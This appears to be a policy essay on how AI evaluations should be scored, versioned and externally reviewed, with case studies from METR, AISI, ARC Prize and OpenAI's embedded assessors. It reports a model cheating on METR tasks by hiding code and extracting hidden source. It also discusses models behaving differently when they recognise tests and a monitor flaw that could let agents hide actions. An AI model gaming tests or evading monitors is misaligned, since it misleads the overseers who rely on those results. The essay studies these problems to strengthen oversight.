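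OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness in July. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, and OpenAI's staff read its attempts to find out why. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that, with the same weights, Sol's score on the public puzzles rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the company kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead.

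OpenAI argues that evaluators should use the settings in its products because customers do. ARC Prize replies, in effect, that a shared minimal harness allows a fair comparison between developers, and that a truly general AI should be able to manage with it. I think each is right about a different question, and a committee has to say which one it is asking. Comparing developers needs the Standard harness, but anyone judging whether a released model is dangerous should give more weight to results with the developer's own settings, because users get those settings and a low score without them would be falsely reassuring.

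ARC Prize now plans to publish both scores, each labelled with its harness, but the labels can get lost when others report the scores. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many news stories, including one of TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, under which Astra scored 62.7%. That is about eight times Sol's score, rather than almost thirteen times.

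### How to score a model that cheats

METR got three very different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol from a single suite. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in its usual harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal what the hidden tests would check. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

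METR (2026) calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, or about four and a half doublings. Even at METR's fastest estimate of the doubling time, 89 days, that is more than a year of progress.

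None of the three ways to score cheating attempts is satisfactory. Counting them as failures can make a model look too weak, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for a skill that the task wasn't meant to measure. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative for METR. It could also make the model look too strong if the model cheats mainly on tasks it can't otherwise do.

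METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It still used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. A committee reviewing this conclusion would need to examine those scores at least as closely as the time horizon.

The problem also affects comparisons between releases. Suppose OpenAI trained the next version of Sol to cheat less without making it any more capable. Under METR's usual rule, the new version's horizon could rise because it would honestly complete some tasks where cheating had counted as failure. METR thinks the prompts in the harness and the wording of the tasks can also affect how often a model cheats. A committee should ask for the results under all three rules and agree before the test which one to use for the trend. It should also ask the evaluator to fix the loopholes and rerun the affected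 tasks, which costs more but could recover some of the missing data.

### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

AISI tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company's computer network. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the first checkpoint completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI later received a newer checkpoint, which completed it in 6 of 10. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's partners also received the newer checkpoint, so a committee still reviewing the first result would have been discussing a version that the partners weren't using.

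It looks as if the success rate doubled, but ten attempts are too few to establish this. A Fisher exact test asks how often chance alone would produce a gap this large if the checkpoints were equally good. There were 9 successes in 20 attempts. If we deal those successes out at random between two groups of ten, the chance that the newer checkpoint gets exactly $k$ of them is

$$P(k) = \frac{\binom{10}{k}\binom{10}{9-k}}{\binom{20}{9}}$$

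Adding the chances for $k = 6, 7, 8$ and $9$ gives

$$\frac{25{,}200 + 5{,}400 + 450 + 10}{167{,}960} \approx 0.185$$

A gap of the same size in the other direction is equally likely, so the two-sided $p$-value is about 0.37. Equally good checkpoints would show a gap at least this large in more than a third of such comparisons. The newer checkpoint would have needed 9 successes out of 10 to get below the usual threshold of 0.05, since 8 would have given a $p$-value of about 0.07.

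The newer checkpoint also did better on a second exercise, Cooling Tower, which it completed in 3 of 10 attempts and the first checkpoint never completed. If AISI also gave the first checkpoint ten attempts at Cooling Tower, a test that combines both exercises gives a $p$-value of about 0.07. So I would guess the newer checkpoint really was stronger, but I wouldn't put a number on the difference. The average number of steps completed would be more informative than the number of full successes, because it also counts progress made in failed attempts.

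Three completions of Cooling Tower are enough to show that the newer checkpoint *can* complete it. A committee needs a larger sample only to estimate how often a model succeeds or how much it has improved. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would need roughly 45 attempts per checkpoint for a good chance of detecting the difference. With AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, this could take up to about 4.5 billion tokens per checkpoint.

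### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It can make a single safety result look too good, and it can also distort comparisons between releases, because one release may be better at recognising tests than another.

Suppose two releases of a model each give harmful answers to 20% of risky requests from real users, but never when they recognise a test. If the older release recognises half of the test prompts, it gives harmful answers to 10% of the full set. If the newer one recognises 90%, the rate is only 2%. The test shows a fivefold improvement, though users are no safer.

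In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and showed them to each model. They asked the model up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether it came from a test or from someone with a real need. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

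The statistic used to summarise the results, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of the three closed developers did best in its family. This is worrying for anyone who compares releases, although Anthropic's oldest model was also from a smaller class, so size may explain part of the rise in its family.

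The measurements are quite sensitive to the method. Li and colleagues chose the questions separately for each model because a fixed set could lower a model's AUROC by up to 0.08, more than the 0.05 difference between the oldest and newest OpenAI models they tested. The source of the real conversations also affects the results. All the models rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as most like real use, and authorship explained about 11% of the variation in scores. The researchers propose a correction for this, but the figures above are uncorrected.

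Asking a model directly whether it is being tested shows only whether it can recognise a test, not whether it would consider the question unprompted, and it may answer dishonestly. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) instead used a simple classifier trained on the internal activity of six open models. In every model, it could separate test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. Outsiders would need the developer's help to do this with a closed model.

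Researchers still disagree about how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they say they are being tested. It also cites an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, and could then make it behave as it did with real users by adjusting its internal activity. This experiment shows that a model can behave differently when it recognises a test, but not that ordinary models do.

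The same paper describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test. Short of declining, a committee could ask for a measure of test awareness alongside every safety result, and refuse to call a new release safer if that awareness has risen sharply. The International Network recommends that evaluators report any test awareness a model expresses.

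### Recording the exact configuration

A committee can ask for a record of what the evaluator tested, since it can't stop developers from changing their models. The record can start with the version details, logs and settings that the International Network asks evaluators to keep. These should cover the harness, the safeguards, the tools, the token and time limits, and the rule for scoring cheating.

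Few published results come with anything like this. Reuel and colleagues propose an evaluation card that would combine information about the benchmark, the model and the test run in one public record, and link each score to the exact part of the benchmark and the scoring rule behind it. When they applied the idea to about 100,000 existing results, 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, the outsiders had provided 16.6% of these settings and the developers none.

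A committee would need to record more than basic settings such as the prompt template, the reasoning setting and the maximum answer length. Without a field for the harness, ARC Prize's two runs of Astra at maximum effort could look identical.

The cards draw on existing sources automatically, which should reduce evaluators' work. Test software such as Inspect also logs results as it runs, so most of the remaining work is checking and labelling. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, reports that the network's members agree on the value of report templates but not on how flexible they should be.

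Developers would face a different problem, since they may consider their system prompts and filters trade secrets. They could show the details only to the committee, or publish a hash, which is a short code calculated from a file. The code changes whenever the file does. Replicate, a company that hosts models, already labels each version with a hash. An evaluator who records it can later check whether the version is the same.

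None of the nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall examined gave outsiders a way to confirm that they were using the model described in the safety report. All nine gave their models versioned names, but only Anthropic identified the version it had evaluated precisely enough for someone to call it up, and it did so only in part. One person scored the developers and a coauthor checked the evidence, so individual scores could be wrong, but scoring errors are unlikely to explain why all nine lacked a way to confirm the model. A hash would help less with closed models than with Replicate's, because outsiders would have to trust the developer to calculate it honestly and to include the safeguards in it.

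### Which changes void a result

Evaluation results would last less than a week if every change to the system voided them. Abraham and Bucknall suggest three levels of response. A large change in capability or refusals would require a full re-evaluation. A measurable drift in the model's answers to a fixed set of prompts would require updated documentation. A change to a component, such as a filter or system prompt, would require a log entry. They give only illustrative thresholds and warn that developers might optimise for the fixed prompts.

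Reviewers have some precedent for applying an earlier model's results to a new one. When METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it relied partly on its earlier finding that small improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to be dangerous. It judged that nothing critical to the risk had changed in the new model's architecture, training incentives or what it could access. It also measured a new time horizon.

I would make the rule depend on what the result claims. The following version is my own illustration.

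| Change | Finding that the model can do something | Finding that it can't | Finding that it behaves safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| New checkpoint | Repeat a few tasks | Void | Void |
| More tools or a larger budget | Stands | Void | Void |
| Weaker safeguards | Stands | Void if tested with safeguards on | Void |
| Compressed weights | Repeat a few tasks | Usually stands | Repeat a few tasks |

Findings of safe behaviour are the most fragile, because every change in the table either voids them or requires a repeat test. Findings that a model can't do something are only slightly less fragile. Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3 was poor evidence of what it couldn't do, since changing two settings tripled its score on the public puzzles.

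Evaluators would have to read the developer's change log and decide which row applies. Developers would have to keep the log and tell the committee about changes they now make quietly. The committee should let developers strengthen a safeguard first and report it afterwards, so that they don't have to wait for permission to fix a dangerous fault.

### Repeating a small test after release

A log depends on the developer's honesty, and it will miss changes the developer doesn't know about, such as a fault at a hosting company. The committee should therefore ask the evaluator to repeat a small part of the test on the released version. The International Network recommends a similar check, comparing a few results with published ones, to detect when a provider is serving a degraded model.

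For example, an evaluator could choose 30 tasks that the model sometimes solves and run each one six times, as METR does in its full evaluations. That makes 180 runs, compared with about 1,000 for a full evaluation. If the model originally succeeded in about half of these runs, the evaluator would usually detect a change of 15 percentage points but would usually be unable to distinguish a change of 5 from noise. The committee has to decide beforehand how large a change would matter. As with the Mythos checkpoints, failing to find a significant difference is not evidence that there is none.

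The repeat should use the original scoring rules. In its guidance on comparability, the International Network explains that whether to keep the original harness as well depends on the purpose. It wants evaluators to judge all answers by the same criteria, but lets them vary prompts and settings when the goal is to find out the most a model can do. The evaluator should keep the harness fixed when testing whether the model itself has changed, but use the released product's settings when testing what users can now do with it, and report that result separately.

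This would cost the evaluator less than a fifth of the original computing bill, but the saving in staff time might be smaller, because someone still has to set up access and check for cheating. The developer would have to allow the test. Six of the nine developers in *Silent Updates* have terms of service that forbid benchmarking or could be read as forbidding it. A public version will also refuse many dangerous tasks, so the evaluator may need the developer to switch off its safeguards again.

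### An expiry date

Even if nobody reports a change, a result becomes less reliable with time. *Evaluation Scores Are Perishable Knowledge Claims* (2026) proposes that every score carry a statement of its scope and a validity window, the period for which people may rely on it. MLCommons marks a grade as obsolete when it replaces the test. A validity window would also cover cases where the test stays the same but the system, or what people can do with it, has changed.

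A committee could let a result expire after a fixed period or at the first change that voids it, whichever comes sooner. The period should be short for findings that a model behaves safely or can't do something. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens, so cheaper computing alone could make those results out of date. A demonstrated ability can stay on the record for much longer if the record names the version that had it.

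Developers could no longer quote an old safety result indefinitely, and some would have to pay for new tests of models they had hardly changed. The burden on evaluators could be heavier. If a committee followed ten models and every result expired after three months, it would need 40 evaluations a year. At METR's minimum of one to two weeks each, one team doing them in turn would need 40 to 80 weeks. The committee could avoid most of this work by extending a result's expiry date when a small repeat test succeeds, and keeping full evaluations for new checkpoints. It should leave expired results online, clearly labeled, because they would still help people study trends.

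## External review of evaluators and developers

To check whether a developer logs its changes honestly, outsiders have to examine the organisation as well as its tests. Some reviewers visit a testing programme once every few years, read its documents and write a report. Others work inside an AI developer while it trains and tests its models. Reviewers have visited school testing programmes occasionally for decades, but AI developers rarely let evaluators work on their premises before 2026.

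### The National Academies' reviews of NAEP

The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government, published two reviews of the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) within about five years. The 2017 review covered NAEP's achievement levels, the score ranges called Basic, Proficient and Advanced. Federal law requires these levels to be used on a trial basis until the head of the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) determines, based on an outside evaluation, that they are reasonable, valid and informative to the public. The Academies' committee wanted evidence that the frameworks, tasks, level descriptions and cut-off scores were consistent with one another before NCES dropped the trial label. Several years later, NCES was still printing the label in its reports.

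The Institute of Education Sciences, the federal agency that contains NCES, commissioned the 2022 review. According to the American Educational Research Association's summary, *National Academies Release Report on the Pragmatic Future for NAEP* (2022), the committee looked at how NCES and the Governing Board run the programme, why its costs had risen, and whether automated scoring or online testing could reduce them.

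Although this was an official review by well-connected experts, the committee couldn't determine how NAEP's money was spent, which was one of its main questions. Congress publishes the total, but the committee found the rest of the budget opaque, including the cost of contractors' work. It therefore asked NCES and the Board to describe their spending completely and to commission an independent audit of NAEP's management, decisions and costs. It recommended giving the auditors enough access to examine the costs in detail, which the committee itself had been unable to do.

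Other recommendations were closer to the work of a standing committee. The Academies wanted smaller, more frequent updates to the frameworks and faster release of raw data to researchers. They also asked NCES to prepare a budget for modernising the Long-Term Trend, so that Congress and the Board could weigh its value against other priorities.

None of this was binding. The Board adopted its present framework policy, with the ten-year maximum and the large panels, in the same month the report came out, so the report's call for smaller updates can have had little influence on it. NCES continued the Long-Term Trend and was preparing another round in 2024. A committee that dissolves after publishing its report can't ask why an agency has ignored its advice. The 1992 panel, whose plan for standing committees NCES only partly adopted, had the same problem.

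The 2022 committee also included people who had helped to run the programme it was reviewing, such as Jack Buckley, who had run NCES, and Andrew Ho, who had sat on the Board. They knew which questions to ask, but their past involvement meant the review was not entirely external.

### NIST's Visiting Committee

The Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, a group of outside reviewers, advises NIST's director on the institute's policies, budget and programmes. Its mandate is continuing but covers all of NIST's work, from manufacturing to cybersecurity.

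NIST (2026) described its AI work in slides for the committee's meeting on 27 March 2026. Its AI centre, then called CAISI, was testing models for dangerous abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology. It had built an imitation of a company's office software, with thousands of invented files, and used it to test whether attackers could hijack AI agents. It had also studied how agents cheat on tests. The slides also covered data-centre security, deepfake detection, and how NIST's own staff use AI.

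NIST then asked the committee how to engage with outside groups, which areas of AI the presentation had missed, and how to speed up partnerships and recruitment. It didn't ask whether the evaluations measure what they should. A member could have raised this under the question about missed areas, but would have had little information to judge it by. For example, NIST told the committee that security benchmarks often overestimate how well models resist attackers who adapt. A reviewer would need the attacks, the logs and probably several days to check this claim.

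The committee can help decide whether NIST spends enough on evaluation, but it is poorly suited to finding faulty tasks. NIST would need a separate group for that, much as NAEP has subject committees under its Board.

### How evaluators got inside

Until recently, AI developers mostly sent their models to evaluators or gave evaluators remote access. According to OpenAI's answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), evaluators could publish what they liked about tests on a released model, but for tests before release they needed OpenAI's approval or had signed a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI made the final decision on what went into its own reports. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes external tests as a way to confirm claims about safety or add to the evidence for them.

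Remote testing can show what a model does, but not how it was trained, what the developer's monitoring missed or which results the developer left out. An embedded assessor, an outside evaluator with ongoing internal access to the developer, could examine all three.

OpenAI tried external review on a small scale in the summer of 2026. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, examined the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters report published by CNA, says the researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them, and their computers stayed in the building.

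METR and Redwood found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. This is good evidence that outsiders can find important faults in three weeks if they can read the code. OpenAI says it has fixed the faults that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't checked the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had removed.

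The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack was shorter. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three researchers initially had two days on site, later extended to six. There was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, though they thought the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers.

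In September, Anthropic pledged to host independent evaluators with employee-level access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on 12 September. In mid-September, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first partner, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. At the end of the month, both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes working with an independent outside auditor or evaluator.

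### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms differ considerably. The table draws on the assessors' announcements and the passages from OpenAI's announcement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it can see | What it can publish |
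|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, code and monitoring records | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Checkpoints, logs and monitoring records from that run | Findings, with redactions of confidential information |
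| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, and selected tests and results | A report on released models only, with redactions |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Internal models and systems | Findings as the work goes on, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Transluce comes closest to reviewing an evaluation suite, because it is assessing OpenAI's tests rather than a model. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce staff will be embedded at OpenAI for six weeks from early December and can read many transcripts from earlier training and tests. They may ask for more access, which OpenAI can grant or refuse, and Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. The two organisations plan a longer assessment in early 2027.

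OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove trade secrets and other non-public information from the public report. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives an unredacted version and can also hear Transluce's complaints about access. The public report excludes results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests worked well on released models but failed on a stronger internal one, the public would learn only that they worked on the released models.

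Apollo Research has the largest announced team. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months, or about 500 person-days. The Hugging Face investigation took at most 18 person-days.

OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch story, also reports that OpenAI may withhold information for technical reasons, for security or to protect intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. One possible objection is that the intellectual property exception could still be used to withhold almost any embarrassing document, since almost all of them contain some intellectual property.

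Another rule limits what Apollo can publish from conversations. If an engineer tells an assessor that the company skipped a test, for example, Apollo can publish this only after OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, but gives the company some control over the evidence most likely to embarrass it.

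The right to describe these limits is an improvement on the summer pilot, because readers of Apollo's report should at least be able to see which questions Apollo couldn't answer.

### The dispute over "employee-like access"

Critics found the November terms much narrower than Altman's promise of "employee-like access". Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR story, quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale. She objects that nobody can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on Apollo's approved list approaches the assessors, they have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

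Von Arx wants interviews because employees point out what an assessor has missed. This matters because an assessor can request a document only if they know, or can guess, that it exists.

METR had published a more demanding standard in October, under which outside researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's assessment is narrower than METR's proposal, which involved a broad survey of misbehaviour. thezvi adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

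OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, a manager at the company, called the access deep and said it covered some of the most sensitive tools and models that its researchers use.

The two sides are partly talking about different things. The access may well be deep enough to answer a specific question, such as whether OpenAI's alignment tests catch deception in a released model. But Altman promised broad access without waiting for a standard, and on that point the critics are right. Mother Jones makes a similar case and adds that OpenAI sets different terms for each assessor, but the magazine isn't neutral because its publisher is suing OpenAI.

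OpenAI has a legitimate worry about security. According to CNA, AI companies fear that evaluators who have worked inside a company could take its secrets to a competitor. Approved devices and supervised visits address this worry without limiting what an assessor may conclude. A ban on publishing anything about internal models is harder to justify on security grounds, because a short statement that a safeguard failed need not reveal how the model works.

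#### The dismissed employees

The argument was more bitter because OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers in October. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for outside evaluators during the Hugging Face investigation. According to thezvi, the stated reason was that they had improperly shared information during a safety collaboration with outsiders.

The three researchers say OpenAI is retreating from its promise. Mikita Balesni recalls that during his last week, he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already committed the company to more, and by his account, nobody had a good answer. Korbak calls the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wants to withdraw quietly.

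The researchers may have broken a confidentiality rule, and OpenAI may also have narrowed its plans. Either way, an employee thinking of telling an assessor about a problem now knows that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute over sharing information. Clear written permission to speak to assessors would help more than a general assurance from management.

#### Can the assessors answer the question?

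Apollo had explained in October what its work would need to establish. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer must be able to make about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine its own or its successors' alignment and control:

1. Training gave the model no incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
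3. The model never attempted it during use inside the company.
4. Monitoring would detect the reasoning behind it.

The third claim is very hard to verify because it says that something never happened. Suppose that one internal session in 10,000 contains an attempt. If assessors read $n$ sessions at random, the chance that they see at least one attempt is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^n$$

For 1,000 sessions this chance is less than 10%, and they would have to read about 30,000 for a 95% chance. Six people can't read that many by hand, so they would depend on automated searches or on OpenAI's own monitors, and a search of flagged sessions would miss whatever the monitors missed. The fourth claim therefore supports the third. If the assessors can show by experiment that the monitors catch nearly all planted attempts, a record without any alarms becomes fairly good evidence.

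*Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 4 December) reported that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, accused OpenAI of treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". EconoTimes is a minor site, so the report needs confirmation. If it is accurate, the pilot could perhaps test the first claim for one model, but could provide almost no evidence about internal use.

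Evaluators also need to keep their test material confidential. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an arrangement with Google under which, according to three Google DeepMind staff, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The secure computation took just over a minute for one confidential biosecurity benchmark. This arrangement could keep hidden tasks from a developer, but it can't replace an embedded assessor because it wouldn't let an evaluator inspect training or interview anyone.

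### Who pays the evaluators

An evaluator can depend on a developer that does not pay it. METR has acknowledged, according to NPR, that the free computing it receives and its work with unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies. METR also shares a building with some AI company staff, and some people on one project had close personal relationships with AI company employees. METR has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy.

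Transluce takes no money for its pilot, although OpenAI provides the computing, equipment and desks. Accenture's position is more awkward because another part of Anthropic works with it to sell AI tools to businesses, which the two companies' announcements didn't mention. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, but a company that might one day sell itself to OpenAI would have reason not to offend it.

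*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* compares such arrangements to financial auditing (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025). Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees, and overlooked signs of fraud. Research also finds that such incentives bias auditors' conclusions in favour of management. This explains why an announcement should disclose the other contract, though it doesn't show that Accenture will do the same as Andersen.

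Their remedy is a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors. Each leading developer would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. With capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion in 2025, a company would have paid about $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society.

The fund would remove the worst incentive, since an assessor could criticise a developer without losing a contract. But it wouldn't give anyone access, which seems to be where developers have the most power. NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, five business days with GPT-6 Astra before release, but gave it four. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of outside evaluations, at least 20 are often necessary. SecureBio reduced the scope of its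 work, and more money would have helped it very little.

Koivula and Tlaie would also make assessors move to a different company after a set period, as British rules require of auditors for listed companies. Rotation limits friendships and dependence, but each new assessor would have to spend months learning the developer's code and monitoring systems. Overlapping terms, which Ho recommends for committees, would reduce the loss of knowledge.

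Strict conflict-of-interest rules could leave hardly anyone eligible to serve as a reviewer. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, counts only a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, expects people with enough expertise to have had some contact with the companies during their careers. A committee probably has to accept some past connections, publish them, and keep members from reviewing systems they worked on. OpenAI's protocols cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

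### What the law requires

When the White House accord was signed in September 2026, NPR reported that no law required outside evaluation. The EU's AI Act recommends it for large developers. The accompanying Code of Practice requires independent assessment in some cases, but signing the code is voluntary.

Illinois' SB 315 provides for annual audits of developers from 2028, while two Californian proposals mainly covered the evaluators. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private certification bodies for renewable three-year periods, and AB 1405 would have made AI auditors enrol with the state and let the public report auditors' misconduct. Both kinds of check are useful, since a mandatory audit by an incompetent auditor might be worse than none.

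The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which four senators introduced in February, went to the Senate's commerce committee. As introduced, the bill would write NIST's AI centre into law and have it support voluntary testing standards. The centre would also test how well existing metrics and evaluations work, which is close to the job of a standing committee. NIST would consult a consortium of outsiders every quarter and report to Congress each year on what the consortium's members had contributed.

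The bill gives NIST no new enforcement powers. It also allows only the centre and the company that supplied confidential material to see it. This might encourage companies to share more, but a committee of outside experts couldn't check the centre's conclusions against the original evidence. The 2022 reviewers of NAEP had a similar problem with its contracts.

### One model or the whole process

An annual audit of a single model would quickly go out of date. A developer that releases a leading model every two and a half months releases about five a year, so an audit of one would leave four unexamined. If an audit began on release day and took as long as METR's investigation at Anthropic, it would end at about the time the next model came out.

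An auditor could instead examine how the developer evaluates all its models. The auditor would check who decides which tests to run, whether anyone can release a model before the results are in, how much time outside testers get, and what happens after a bad result. Such findings stay relevant longer because the same process may be used for later models. If four days was too short for SecureBio to test Astra properly, it will be too short for the next model, unless OpenAI changes its schedule.

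The auditor would still need to examine particular releases to see whether staff follow the rules. It could choose them at random at the end of the year. Suppose a developer has released five models and skipped a required test on one. An auditor who examines two has a 40% chance of picking that model. If the developer skipped tests on two models, the chance of picking at least one of them is 70%. Because the developer couldn't predict which releases the auditor would choose, it would have to keep complete logs and the original checkpoints for all five.

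Process audits can become outdated because the process may change almost as fast as the models. METR and Redwood examined OpenAI's monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it while they worked. Their findings remain valuable because they identify mistakes that OpenAI could repeat, but they don't show how safe the expanded system is.

A developer can also follow a careful procedure with a bad test, so a reviewer has to read the tasks and try the scorer. An auditor who only checked that three engineers had judged every task in SWE-bench Verified would have approved the suite despite its faults.

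Audits therefore differ greatly in how much assurance they give, and readers need to know how much a particular audit offers. AVERI, an institute that Miles Brundage founded in January 2026 after leading policy research at OpenAI, has proposed four AI Assurance Levels to indicate this. MINT reports that AVERI's founding framework had 47 co-authors.

A law with an annual deadline could sensibly require a yearly audit of the process, including a random selection of past releases, and a short test of each new model between audits. If a developer substantially changed its monitoring or release rules, the auditor would return early to examine the changed part. A standing committee could provide continuity by keeping a list of unresolved faults and giving it to each new auditor, who would begin by checking whether they had been fixed.
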